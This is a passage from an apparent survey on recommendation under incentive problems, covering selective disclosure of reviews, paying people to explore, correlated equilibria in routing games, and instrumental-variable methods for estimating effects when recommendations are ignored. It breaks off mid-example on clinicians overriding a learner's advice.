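Immorlica and colleagues show people past reviews instead of bare recommendations. Before anyone arrives, the principal decides whose reviews each person will see, and it can publish this plan. Because the reviews don't exist yet, it can't pick them to make an option look good. If a person sees someone's review, she also sees every review that person saw. She can therefore take the data at face value, without asking why earlier people chose as they did.

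The simplest plan divides early arrivals into separate focus groups. Members of a group see only the earlier results from that group, and everyone who arrives after the groups finish sees all their results. In the previous section's example, people who start from a single trial eventually abandon the new and better option with probability 2/3. With 20 groups, each starting from its own trial, the chance that all of them abandon it is about 1 in 3,300. On average, six or seven groups stay with it and produce plenty of results for later arrivals.

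This plan tries bad options too often because it fixes the amount of exploration in advance. Immorlica and colleagues improve it by adding people who see the results of some groups but not others. If one option is clearly better, these people choose it. If the options are close, chance differences between the groups' results lead some people to try each option, which produces more data when it is needed. With several such levels, regret is of order √T for a fixed number of options, up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as without any incentive problem. Kalvit and colleagues point out that this method's regret grows much faster with the number of options than that of Thompson sampling.

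Selective disclosure requires very little rationality from people. They only need to estimate each option's success rate as close to its average in the data they see, and the principal doesn't need to know their priors. The principal must still keep its promise about whose results it shows. It also withholds some information, so a person in an unlucky group may reject an option that has done well elsewhere. Under the best of the plans, though, everyone sees a substantial share of the history.

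### Paying people to explore

A principal can pay people to try an option instead of hiding information from them. In Frazier and colleagues' 2014 model, everyone sees all earlier results, and each person takes the option with the highest sum of expected reward and payment. If A has proved to be worth 1, a payment of 0.6 will get one person to try B. A proves to be worth 1 only half the time, so the principal pays 0.3 on average, and the expected reward of each later person rises by 0.1. With noisy rewards, the principal has to pay for many trials. *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) describes Frazier and colleagues' main question as the trade-off between these payments and the principal's long-run reward, with later rewards counting for less.

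Their model assumes that everyone values money in the same way. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (2015) extends it to people who value money differently. These differences also affect who appears in the log. A discount attracts customers who care about prices, and payment for joining a medical trial may appeal more to poorer patients. If these people also respond differently to the option, the results that the principal pays for will be misleading about everyone else. Mansour and colleagues add that money may not make up for a bad medical outcome.

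Paying people to explore isn't always worth the expense. *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020) presents a method whose total payments grow more slowly than the number of people. On real datasets, letting people choose greedily without payments worked well, although the paid method consistently did better on some synthetic data.

Payments may be most useful at the start, when persuasion is slowest. Thompson sampling needs some initial results for each option, but the number doesn't depend on how many people come later. Sellke and Slivkins, like Hu and colleagues, note that the principal can buy these results. On a restaurant platform, the restaurants could pay for their own first trials through an entry fee. Sellke and Slivkins show that if people's prior beliefs are Beta distributions of limited strength, the number of trials each restaurant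 has to fund grows only logarithmically with the number of restaurants.

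## Recommendations to several people whose choices affect each other

The methods in the previous section assume that a person's reward doesn't depend on what other people choose. This is roughly true of most medicines, but not of roads. A navigation app can save one driver time by sending her down a clear road, but if it sends every driver there, the road fills up. Drivers who expect this have reason to ignore the advice. In simulated city traffic, *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) found that navigation advice helps when few drivers use it, but that the benefit shrinks or disappears when many drivers get similar advice.

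### Two drivers and two roads

Suppose two drivers are heading for the same narrow bridge, and each can take a short road or a long one. Traffic from the short road has priority at the bridge. Each cell of the table gives the first driver's payoff and then the second driver's.

| | Second driver takes the short road | Second driver takes the long road |
|---|---|---|
| First driver takes the short road | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
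| First driver takes the long road | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

A driver who expects the other driver to take the long road should take the short one, for a payoff of 9 instead of 7. This is good advice if the app gives it to only one of them, but if both receive it, each does better by ignoring it. Sending both down the long road doesn't work either, because each would gain 2 by switching to the short one.

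The app can do better by randomizing and telling each driver only her own recommendation. Suppose it picks one of three plans with equal probability: only the first driver takes the short road, only the second does, or both take the long road. A driver who hears "short" knows that the other heard "long", so she gets 9 by following and 7 by switching. A driver who hears "long" can't tell which the other heard. Following gets her 3 or 7, an average of 5, while switching gets her 0 or 9, an average of 4.5. Each has reason to follow if she expects the other to. They average 6.33 each, compared with 6 if the app tossed a coin to decide who takes the short road, and 5.4 in the equilibrium where they randomize independently.

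The economist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974 under the name correlated equilibrium. Let x be the probability distribution from which the principal draws its recommendations, and uᵢ the payoff of agent i. Then x is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every action aᵢ that she may hear and every alternative aᵢ′,

Σ x(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0

where the sum runs over a₋ᵢ, the possible recommendations to everyone else. The left side is the agent's incentive to deviate: her expected gain from switching, multiplied by the probability that she hears aᵢ. For "short" it is 1/3 × (7 − 9) = −2/3. For "long" it is 1/3 × (0 − 3) + 1/3 × (9 − 7) = −1/3.

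The inequality for "long" limits how often the app can send both drivers down the long road. Suppose it did so with probability 0.8 and used each of the other two plans with probability 0.1. Each driver would average 6.8 if both followed the recommendations, but the incentive to ignore "long" would be 0.1 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.3, so they wouldn't follow them. The app can send both down the long road with probability at most 3/7, which gives each driver an average of 6.43.

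This is the incentive-compatibility constraint for one agent at a time, except that the agent is now unsure about other people's actions rather than an option's quality. Aumann (1987) proved in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that play must form a correlated equilibrium if the players share a prior and it is common knowledge that they all maximize their expected payoffs. The shared prior is the contested assumption, and a principal can help create one by publicly announcing x. Even then, following the recommendations is not the only equilibrium. If each driver expects the other to ignore the app, its recommendations contain no information about what the other will do, so both may as well ignore it.

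### Whether people follow in the laboratory

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, ran an experiment with these payoffs but without the story about roads. Their 192 participants played against changing opponents for 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. The experimenters read the distribution of recommendations aloud, and each participant then saw only her own recommendation. The last column shows how often choices would have matched the recommendations if people had ignored them and randomized as in the independent equilibrium.

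| Recommendations | Correlated equilibrium? | Average payoff if all follow | Followed | Expected if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short and one long (2/3), both long (1/3) | Yes | 6.33 | 73% | 53% |
| Always one short and one long | Yes | 6.00 | 67% | 50% |
| One short and one long (0.8), both short (0.2) | Yes | 4.80 | 54% | 48% |
| One short and one long (0.2), both long (0.8) | No | 6.80 | 60% | 58% |

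People mostly ignored the recommendations that violate the inequality, although following them would have paid best. They also gave little weight to recommendations from a correlated equilibrium that pays less than they could expect without advice, so satisfying the inequality isn't enough to make people follow a recommendation. With the recommendations they followed most often, people earned an average of 5.44 a round, only slightly more than the 5.39 they earned without recommendations.

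In an earlier experiment with a similar game, Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, found that participants were reluctant to follow certain recommendations. They did follow them when their opponents were robots that always complied, even if another person received the robot's earnings. Participants therefore seem to have been reluctant because they doubted that other people would follow, rather than because they objected to how the payoffs were shared. Later laboratory studies have mostly agreed that people follow recommendations from a correlated equilibrium and tend to ignore other recommendations.

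### Learning payoffs from deviations

An app that doesn't know the drivers' payoffs can't check the inequality. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal in this position, called a moderator. In each round, the principal commits to a distribution x, draws a recommendation for each agent and delivers it privately. The agents know x. The principal sees the agents' actions but never their payoffs.

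Suppose the app always recommends "long" to the first driver and recommends "short" to the second with probability q. If the first driver expects the second to follow the recommendation, switching to the short road gains her 2 with probability 1 − q and loses her 3 with probability q. She gains on average as long as q is below 0.4. The app can find this threshold by trying q = 0.5, then 0.25 if she never switches or 0.75 if she does, and halving the remaining range each time. Ten such steps locate the threshold to within about 0.001, and a threshold of 0.4 implies that the ratio of her possible gain to her possible loss is 2 to 3.

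Because each step halves the remaining range, the number of distributions the principal must try grows only with the logarithm of the precision. For n agents with up to m actions each and M possible combinations of actions, Alanqary and colleagues prove that on the order of nmM · log(1/ε) distributions are enough to learn all the payoff differences, apart from their scale, to within an error of order ε. They assume that payoff differences are neither tiny nor unlimited, and that no action is weakly dominated, meaning never better and sometimes worse than another action.

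With only two roads, it doesn't matter how the driver chooses among improvements, because there is at most one. With three, it does. Under best-response feedback, an agent always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Under quantal-response feedback, she may take any action that is at least as good as the recommended one, and the probability of each rises exponentially with its advantage. (Standard quantal-response models also allow changes for the worse.)

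Suppose the first driver can also take a ring road. In one version of the game, it pays her 4 whatever the other driver does. In another, it pays her 1 if the other takes the long road and 5 if the other takes the short one. When the other driver takes the short road with probability 0.6, her expected payoffs are:

| Her road | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Long | 4.6 | 4.6 |
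| Ring | 4.0 | 3.4 |

If the app recommends "short", a best-responding driver takes the long road in both versions. Her best choice is the same in both versions at every value of q: the short road below 0.4, the long road between 0.4 and 0.75, and the ring road above 0.75. The app can therefore never learn from her behaviour which version is real. It can learn this from a quantal-responding driver, because she sometimes switches from the short road to the ring road in the first version but never does in the second.

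The driver's best responses show that moving from the long road to the ring road gains 1 in one case for every 3 it loses in the other, but not whether the amounts are 1 and 3 or 2 and 6. Comparing the short road with the ring road fixes the scale of this move relative to the move from short to long, because the change in payoff from short to ring must equal the change from short to long plus the change from long to ring. Once the app has the ratio of gain to loss for all three moves, only one overall scale for the driver remains undetermined.

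Quantal responses still don't reveal the overall scale of each agent's payoffs, or any part of those payoffs that depends only on what the others do. Adding 100 to the first driver's payoff whenever the second takes the long road would change none of her choices. These unknowns don't affect predictions of whether she will follow a recommendation, but they matter if the app is meant to choose the best plan for the drivers overall, because her behaviour doesn't show how much the other driver's choice hurts or helps her.

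The extra information from quantal responses can also be slow to arrive, because an agent who almost always picks her best action rarely reveals her second choice. To decide whether an agent would ever make a particular deviation, the principal has to repeat the same distribution up to m · e^(βC) · ln(1/δ) times, where m is the number of actions, β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action, C is the largest payoff difference and δ is the acceptable chance of error. With three actions and a 1 percent chance of error, that is about 38 repetitions if βC is 1, and about 300,000 if it is 10.

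### Giving good advice before the payoffs are known

A principal that only wants people to follow its recommendations doesn't need to tell the two versions apart. A recommendation satisfies the correlated-equilibrium inequality exactly when it is a best response, so games with the same best responses have the same correlated equilibria. This helps explain why one algorithm from Alanqary and colleagues works under both kinds of feedback.

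The algorithm keeps the set of payoffs consistent with what agents have done so far. It picks a guess near the centre of this set, computes a correlated equilibrium for that guess and draws recommendations from it. If everyone follows the recommendations, it keeps the same guess. If someone deviates, the guess is wrong, because under the guessed payoffs she had nothing to gain. The algorithm then removes the payoffs under which deviating would have made her worse off, and guesses again.

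Regret in each round is defined here as the sum of the agents' incentives to deviate to the actions they took, so it is zero when everyone follows the recommendations. Over T rounds, the total is at most of order nM · log T, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the bound. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of agents, because M does. For example, 20 drivers with two roads each have more than a million possible combinations. Low regret also doesn't guarantee good outcomes, since an app that always used the correlated equilibrium worth 4.80 would have no regret.

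The algorithm learns only from deviations, which is a reason not to treat noncompliance as noise. Suppose both drivers always follow the equal mixture of three plans. Their compliance with "long" shows only that the loss from meeting another car on the short road is at least as large as the gain from having that road to oneself. If the gain is 2, the loss could be 3 or 300. The point at which a driver starts to deviate gives the ratio of loss to gain.

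A recommendation is informative when the person might have refused it. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models an evacuation planner who learns how readily travellers follow advice. When the recommended route is the one they would have taken anyway, the planner can't tell whether they listened. In early 2017, commuters in the Dutch city of Enschede took the route that an app advised 88 percent of the time when it was their usual one, but only 31 percent of the time when it was a detour meant to ease congestion for everyone. The experiment had just 28 participants, but the 88 percent is clearly weak evidence of their willingness to take advice. Detours can also affect later compliance. In the model by Guo and colleagues, travellers become less likely to follow advice after a detour turns out slower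 than their familiar route.

### Agents who do not know how the advice is made

Alanqary and colleagues assume that agents know x and act as if everyone else will follow their recommendations. The second assumption is implausible while the principal is still learning, because it will often recommend actions that people have reason to refuse. Suppose an app tells two drivers to take the long road, and each would gain by switching to the short road only if the other stays on the long one. A driver who expects the other to switch will stay, and the app will wrongly infer that having the short road to herself is worth little to her. The model also leaves out agents who deviate to mislead the principal.

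Mistakes about x cause a similar error. Suppose the first driver's estimate of q is always halfway between the true value and 0.5. She then stops switching when q reaches 0.3, because she thinks it is 0.4. The app would infer that her gain and loss are in the ratio 3 to 7 instead of 2 to 3, and no amount of data of this kind would correct it.

People can follow advice without knowing the rule behind it. In *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, Zhu and Savla (2022) had 33 students each choose among three routes 100 times. The recommendations came from a correlated equilibrium, but participants saw only travel-time forecasts, the recommended route and a rating based on earlier participants' reviews. The overall rate of following the recommendations settled at about 87 percent. The design pushed this rate up, because the instructions told participants to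 follow in proportion to the rating, their bonus depended on choosing as earlier participants had, and the slider for reviews started at the top mark.

Of the 33, 21 said they simply followed the recommendation whenever the rating was above some level, on average about 4.2 out of 5. A principal facing such people can get high compliance by building a good reputation. But their deviations depend on the rating, so the principal can't use those deviations to work out payoffs in the way the theory proposes.

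Compliance tends to be lower outside the laboratory. *Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal Route Advice* (Djukic, Wilmink and colleagues, 2016) describes a field trial of a route-advice app in Amsterdam. Around half of the travellers who received advice were willing to follow it, and habits and preferred routes made them less likely to do so. In Enschede, some people who refused the detour said they didn't think their own choice would affect traffic.

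A principal can avoid some of this by asking people to give up very little. Google Research changed the Google Maps algorithm in ten large US cities to favour alternative routes with similar travel times, and reports that redirecting even a small fraction of trips measurably improved driving speeds across a city. Drivers who follow such advice lose almost no time, so the advice comes close to satisfying the correlated-equilibrium inequality even if none of them knows how the app chooses routes.

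## Estimating effects when recommendations are ignored

A driver who ignores her navigation app reveals something about her preferences, but a principal often needs to know how an action affects the people who take it. The log can be badly misleading here, because people's private types affect both what they do and how they fare. The employment office with the training course has this problem if some people enrol against its advice and others refuse to enrol when advised to.

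### Dividing by take-up

Suppose the course raises everyone's chance of having a job a year later by 0.1. The office recommends it to a randomly chosen half of the people who come in. Always-takers enrol whatever the office recommends, never-takers never enrol, and compliers follow the recommendation. Assume for now that there are no defiers, who would do the opposite of the recommendation.

| Type | Share of people | Chance of a job without the course | Chance with the course |
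|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 30% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Never-takers | 30% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Compliers | 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

All the always-takers and half of the compliers enrol. A year later, 62 percent of enrollees have a job, compared with 28 percent of those who did not enrol. This difference of 34 percentage points is more than three times the true effect, because most enrollees had good prospects anyway.

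The office can avoid this bias by comparing people according to whether it recommended the course to them, regardless of whether they enrolled. Of those who received the recommendation, 47 percent have a job, compared with 43 percent of the others. This difference of 0.04 is the intent-to-treat effect, the effect of recommending the course. Confounding doesn't distort it, because random selection gives both halves the same mix of types. But it is smaller than the effect of the course, because the recommendation changes only whether compliers enrol, raising overall enrolment from 30 percent to 70 percent. If these 40 extra enrolments per 100 people produce 4 extra jobs, each one raises the chance of a job by 0.1.

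This calculation is the Wald estimator:

effect = (average y if z = 1 − average y if z = 0) / (take-up if z = 1 − take-up if z = 0)

Here z = 1 means that the office recommended the course, and take-up is the share of people who enrol. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (Kallus, 2017) traces the estimator to a 1940 paper by Abraham Wald on fitting lines to data with errors in both variables. In the Job Training Partnership Act evaluation, take-up differed by about 58 percentage points between the groups, so the estimated effect of training would be about 1.7 times the difference in their outcomes.

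The office can work out the job rate for compliers as a group, though it can't identify them individually, since someone who enrols after a recommendation may be an always-taker. Everyone who enrols without a recommendation is an always-taker, and 70 percent of them get jobs. Those who enrol after a recommendation are always-takers and compliers in the ratio 3 to 4, and 59 percent of them get jobs, so the rate for compliers who enrol must be about 50 percent. The same reasoning gives 40 percent for compliers who don't enrol. The office can't estimate the effect on always-takers, because the log contains no always-taker who stayed out of the course.

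### Bandits that see who complied

A bandit algorithm shifts its recommendations towards whichever option seems to work better, rather than keeping an even split, so it needs a rule for crediting each result to an option. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) compares three such rules. The table shows the effect each rule would give if the office recommended the course to half of the people.

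| Option credited with the result | Same baseline of 0.4 for all, true effect 0.1 | Baselines as above, true effect 0.1 | Baselines as above, true effect −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one recommended | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| The one taken | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| The one recommended, but only if the person took it | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

If all types have the same prospects, there is no confounding, and compliance data speed up learning. The algorithm can look for a difference of 0.10 instead of 0.04, which takes roughly a sixth as many people.

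If the course is harmful and the types have different prospects, using compliance data can lead an algorithm to learn the wrong recommendation. Always-takers do so well that the course appears to help the people who took it. An algorithm that credits the option taken would keep recommending the course, losing 4 jobs per 100 people, and its regret would grow in proportion to the number of people. Discarding everyone who didn't comply doesn't help. Della Penna and colleagues give a similar example in which rich, healthy patients always take a harmful treatment and poorer, sicker ones take it only when it is prescribed.

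Crediting the recommended option is slower but safe. The recommendations are then the arms of an ordinary bandit, and the usual regret bounds apply.

Della Penna and colleagues propose two algorithms designed to benefit from compliance data without the risk. The first runs three bandits that assign credit in different ways, while a fourth learns which of them performs best. Its regret is of order √T. The second relies mainly on Thompson sampling, which credits the recommended option. It draws twice from the Thompson sampler each round and uses the first algorithm only if the two draws differ. If Thompson sampling has a 1 percent chance of choosing the wrong option out of two, the draws differ about 2 percent of the time. Learning from compliance data therefore affects mostly the early rounds, and regret stays of order log T.

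In 2016, they tested these algorithms in simulations based on the International Stroke Trial, which has compliance and survival data for 19,422 patients. Compared with random assignment, the two algorithms saved 9.2 and 8.9 extra lives per 10,000 simulated patients, and ordinary Thompson sampling saved 7.9. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the two algorithms do better than ordinary Thompson sampling. They also had to guess what noncompliant patients had taken. For example, they assumed that noncompliant patients assigned to aspirin didn't take it and that noncompliant patients in the control group did.

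Later work focuses more on estimating effects. In a 2026 review, Della Penna describes a method by Oprescu, Cho and Kallus that adjusts how often it recommends a treatment to estimate the treatment's average effect as precisely as possible. Its confidence intervals are designed to stay valid in large samples even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop whenever they like.

### When the best recommendation is not the best treatment

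An algorithm that credits outcomes to recommendations will find the best recommendation, but that may not be a recommendation for the best treatment. Kallus gives an example with three treatments. Five of every eight patients are compliers, who take whatever the doctor recommends. The other three take treatment 1 if the doctor recommends 1 or 2, and treatment 2 if the doctor recommends 3.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 |
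|---|---|---|---|
| Average value to a complier | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average value to one of the others | −4 | 0 | −2 |

Recommending treatment 1 helps the compliers but harms the others, for a total of 5 − 12 = −7. Recommending treatment 3 gives a total of 0, because compliers take treatment 3 and the others respond by taking treatment 2. Treatment 3 is therefore the best recommendation, although it isn't the best treatment for anyone.

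Kallus defines four kinds of regret, which are all equal if everyone complies. Here they differ. The table gives each one per eight patients.

| Regret | Standard of comparison | Always recommend 1 | Always recommend 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-to-treat | The best single recommendation | 7 | 0 |
| Static treatment | Giving everyone the best single treatment | 2 | −5 |
| Latent-class | Giving each type its best treatment | 12 | 5 |
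| Compliers' | Giving compliers their best treatment, and ignoring everyone else | 0 | 5 |

Static treatment regret can be negative, because people who deviate sometimes do better with the treatment they choose than they would under any uniform treatment. Here, latent-class regret grows in proportion to the number of patients whatever the algorithm does, since no single recommendation leads both groups to their best treatment. For clinical trials, Kallus prefers compliers' regret. A trial mainly aims to find the best treatment, and more people may comply once there is good evidence for it.

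Standard bandit algorithms incur high compliers' regret because they keep intent-to-treat regret low. In the example, they learn to recommend treatment 3 almost every time, which gives compliers the wrong treatment. Kallus proves that whenever the best recommendation for the whole population isn't the best treatment for compliers, the sum of the two regrets grows in proportion to the number of people, so no algorithm can keep both low.

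The conflict disappears when there are two options and no defiers, as in the course example. The recommendation doesn't change what always-takers and never-takers do, so the two regrets are identical. Defiers can bring the conflict back even if the course helps everyone equally. If 30 percent of people are compliers and 40 percent are defiers, recommending the course lowers enrolment, so a standard algorithm learns to advise against the course even though it works.

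For such cases, Kallus assumes that the difference in value between any two treatments doesn't depend on compliance type. The average outcome after each recommendation is then a mixture of the treatments' average outcomes, weighted by take-up. If m₁ and m₀ are the population's average chances of a job with and without the course, the office in the original example can write

0.47 = 0.7 · m₁ + 0.3 · m₀

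0.43 = 0.3 · m₁ + 0.7 · m₀

and solve these equations to get m₁ = 0.5 and m₀ = 0.4. With more options there are more equations, and the learner needs take-up to vary enough between recommendations for them to have a unique solution.

Kallus's algorithms estimate these averages and usually recommend the treatment with the highest one, but keep trying every recommendation at a declining rate. Compliers' regret is then of order log T if the rate is set correctly, but the correct rate depends on quantities that aren't known in advance. A version that estimates the rate worked well in a small 2017 simulation but has no guarantee. In 2026, Della Penna proposed an algorithm that needs no such tuning when people fall into a limited number of observable groups.

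### Winning compliance over time

Kallus treats compliance as fixed, but people may become more willing to follow recommendations as evidence builds up. Ngo and colleagues start from a situation where nobody complies. People take the treatment if they believe it will help them and refuse it if they expect harm. The principal has no results yet, so its recommendations contain no information and change nobody's mind. Take-up is the same with or without a recommendation, so the Wald estimator would divide by zero.

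The principal therefore first records what people choose without any recommendations. The gap between the average outcomes of takers and refusers is biased, just as the 0.34 was, but refusers have some idea of how large the bias is likely to be. The principal sets a threshold equal to a bound on the bias refusers expect, plus a margin for sampling error and a further 0.5. If the gap exceeds this threshold, even a refuser would conclude that the treatment works.

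The next step uses hidden exploration. The principal recommends the treatment to a randomly chosen share ρ of the next group of people. It recommends the treatment to the others only if the gap exceeded the threshold. A refuser who hears "treatment" can't tell which case she is in, and Ngo and colleagues prove that she will follow if

ρ ≤ P / (P + 4h)

where P is the probability that she gave in advance to such a large gap, and h is the average harm she expected from the treatment. If P is 0.02 and h is 0.25, ρ can be about 2 percent.

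This method turns the refusers into compliers, while the people who wanted the treatment anyway keep taking it. If the gap was below the threshold, which is the usual case, only the people in the experiment hear "treatment", and the principal can calculate a Wald estimate. (If the gap was above it, everyone hears "treatment" and there is no comparison group.)

Ngo and colleagues also bound the error of the Wald estimate for a finite number of people, n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

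2σ · √(2n · log(2/δ)) / |Σ (aᵢ − ā)(zᵢ − z̄)|

where σ measures how much baseline outcomes vary, aᵢ and zᵢ are person i's action and recommendation, and ā and z̄ are their averages. If the principal recommends the treatment to a share q of people, and this raises take-up by d, the sum is about n · q(1 − q) · d. The bound therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but it also grows in proportion to 1/d. If the difference in take-up is a tenth as large, the principal needs a hundred times as many people for the same guarantee.

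A small ρ also makes learning slow. In simulations from 2021, Ngo and colleagues found that ρ generally had to be between 0.001 and 0.008. With ρ = 0.001 and half of the people open to persuasion, as in their main simulation, their bound guarantees an error below 0.5 with 95 percent confidence only after about 600 million people. The bound is very conservative, since the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.1 after about 400,000 people. Even that is a lot of people for a rough estimate. In this simulation, the naive comparison was off by about 0.1 no matter how long it ran.

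The principal therefore moves to a faster method once its estimate is good enough to persuade some people. It recommends the treatment and the alternative equally often until it is confident which one is better, then recommends that one to everyone. A person who hears a recommendation doesn't know whether the comparison is still going on. If she was inclined to refuse the treatment, she will follow recommendations as long as, for some number τ between 0 and 1, the principal's initial estimate is accurate to within

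τ · P(effect > τ) / 4

If a person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the effect is above 0.5, the estimate must be accurate to within 0.025 to persuade her to comply. As the estimate improves, people who are more sceptical also comply, until eventually everyone does.

Over a large number of people, T, regret compared with giving everyone the better option is of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm could achieve this if compliance were fixed. For example, if 30 percent of people always refused a treatment worth 0.1, regret would grow by at least 0.03 per person.

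Unlike earlier methods of hidden exploration, this one lets the principal start by persuading only some people, who need not include the most sceptical. However, the principal must know P and h, or at least bounds on them.

### The published rule as an instrument

A principal that scores people instead of advising them can use its scoring rule as the instrument. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021), a university predicts applicants' college grades from a weighted sum of features, such as school grades and scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. It publishes the weights, and applicants direct their effort accordingly. An applicant's private type, which includes her family background, affects her initial features, how much she gains from effort, and her later college grades. An ordinary regression of college grades on features is therefore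 confounded.

Suppose the university changes the weights from time to time, for reasons unrelated to who is applying. The new weights lead applicants to change their features, but affect college grades only through those features. With one feature, the estimate is again a ratio. If a higher weight on school grades raises applicants' average school grade by 0.4 points and their later college grade by 0.2 points, each extra point of school grade raises the college grade by 0.5 points. If a higher weight on SAT scores raises the scores but leaves college grades unchanged, higher scores don't cause better college grades.

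With several features, the university runs one regression to find how the weights affect the features, and another to find how the weights affect the outcome. Combining the two gives the effect of each feature on the outcome. This method is called two-stage least squares, and the Wald estimator is its simplest case. Miller and colleagues showed that designing rules that improve people requires causal knowledge, which the university gets here by changing its own rule.

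This method depends on people responding to the rule, so gaming is useful here even though it makes prediction harder. The method would probably work poorly with a secret rule. In the Kenyan experiment, people who could not see the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction, so changing the weights would have had little consistent effect.

The university can also make small random changes to the weights. Harris and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks at least as fast as 1/(s²√T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of applicants and s² is the variance of each weight. Larger changes speed up learning but make the university treat similar applicants less alike.

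A 2021 test of the method used simulated applicants modelled on data from 1,000 real students. SAT scores had no effect on college grades in the simulation, but ordinary regression estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised the college grade by about 0.05 points, and more data did not correct this. The instrumental-variable estimate approached the true values over the course of 5,000 applicants. The simulated applicants knew the weights and responded to them perfectly, so the test doesn't show whether real applicants respond strongly or consistently enough for the method to work.

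### Noncompliance over several steps

Yu and colleagues extended this approach in 2022 to decisions that affect later ones. In their strategic Markov decision process, the principal observes a state, such as a shop's stock levels, and takes an action, such as recommending a product. A new agent with a private type arrives and does what is best for her at that moment. Her response affects the principal's reward and the next state. Her type also affects both directly, so estimating rewards or state changes straight from the log gives misleading results.

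In their application to noncompliant users, the shop recommends a product and sees what the customer actually buys. If wealthy customers tend to ignore recommendations for cheap products and also spend more in general, average revenue for each product bought will be a biased guide to what the shop gains by selling it. The state and the recommendation together serve as the instrument. If R(s, b) is the revenue from selling product b in state s, and r is the revenue in the log, the correct R satisfies

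average of [r − R(s, b)] = 0

for every combination of state and recommendation. The average includes all customers who received that recommendation in that state, whatever they bought. In the course example, this condition gives the same two equations that Kallus's method solves.

The principal in this model can't experiment and has only a log of K past sequences of decisions. Many sets of estimates may fit the log about equally well, especially for actions that rarely appear in it. Yu and colleagues therefore have the principal use pessimism. For each policy, it calculates the lowest total reward under any set of estimates that fits the log well enough, and then it chooses the policy with the highest such minimum. If one policy would earn between 5 and 6 and another between 2 and 9, it chooses the first. This prevents the principal from choosing an untested policy just because the data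 are too sparse to rule out a high reward.

With standard classes of reward function, such as linear ones, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. The logged data must cover the situations the best policy would lead to, but need not cover those that every other policy would lead to. The bound also includes a factor that grows as the instrument weakens. In the course example, this factor is 1/0.4 = 2.5, where 0.4 is the difference in take-up.

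The result assumes that private types are independent from one step to the next. This is plausible if a different customer arrives each time, but usually not if the same one keeps returning. The principal must also know how types are distributed in the population it is planning for and how each type would respond, which is a demanding requirement because it can't observe types. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method on data.

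### When the instrument fails

Weak take-up is the easiest problem to notice because the principal can measure it in its own log. Suppose only 4 percent of people in the course example were compliers instead of 40 percent. With 10,000 people, the standard error of the Wald estimate would rise from about 0.025 to about 0.25, which is far too large to detect an effect of 0.1. The algorithm that Della Penna proposed in 2026 reports an interval that includes every possible value until the data show that take-up differs enough between recommendations, and only then calculates treatment effects.

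A precise estimate may still describe only some of the people. If effects vary with type and there are no defiers, the Wald estimator gives the average effect on compliers, which Imbens and Angrist called the local average treatment effect in 1994. Suppose the course would lower never-takers' chance of a job by 0.2, perhaps because they would give up a better opportunity. The estimate would still be 0.1, but making everyone take the course would raise employment by only 0.01. When compliance changes over time, so does the group the estimate describes. Ngo and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming the treatment has the same effect on everyone.

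When there are defiers, the Wald estimate may not match the effect on any group. If the course raises the chance of a job by 0.1 for compliers, who are 30 percent of people, and by 0.4 for defiers, who are 10 percent, recommending it lowers the employment rate by 0.01 and raises the enrolment rate by 0.2. The Wald estimate is therefore −0.05, although the course helps both groups.

Recommendations can also affect outcomes directly. If a letter recommending the course encourages people to look harder for work, and this raises their chance of a job by 0.02 whether they enrol or not, the intent-to-treat effect becomes 0.06 and the Wald estimate 0.15. With only 4 percent compliers, the same direct effect would raise the Wald estimate to 0.6. More data wouldn't reduce this error. The office could check whether the letter changes outcomes for people who can't enrol whatever it recommends, for example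 because the course is full in their town. Any effect on them must be direct.

Published rules can have the same problem. Harris and colleagues cite a related model by Shavit and colleagues, in which people can change hidden factors that affect the outcome, and suggest that it could apply to car insurance. Drivers who learn that their insurer rewards low mileage might also start driving more carefully, which the insurer doesn't record. The insurer would then attribute the whole reduction in accidents to lower mileage, even though careful driving caused part of it.

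## Choosing advice when some of it will be ignored

A principal that knows exactly what each treatment does still has to decide what to recommend, because someone else makes the final choice. Della Penna therefore distinguishes two ways of valuing a policy. Write C(z) for the action a person takes after recommendation z, and Y(a) for her outcome if she takes action a. A policy π turns her features x into the name of a recommendation or a treatment, and has

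recommendation value = average of Y(C(π(x)))

treatment value = average of Y(π(x))

A recommendation policy can be judged by what it achieves as people use it, overrides included, or by what it would achieve if the principal could impose it. The two values are equal if everyone complies. In Kallus's example with three treatments, the best recommendation achieved more than any single treatment the principal could impose.

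### A clinician who knows more than the learner

Della Penna proves this can happen with an even simpler example. Suppose each patient responds to only one of two treatments, and half respond to each. The clinician can tell which one will work, but nothing in the learner's data separates the two groups. The learner can either leave the choice to the clinician or recommend treatment 1, which she then uses.

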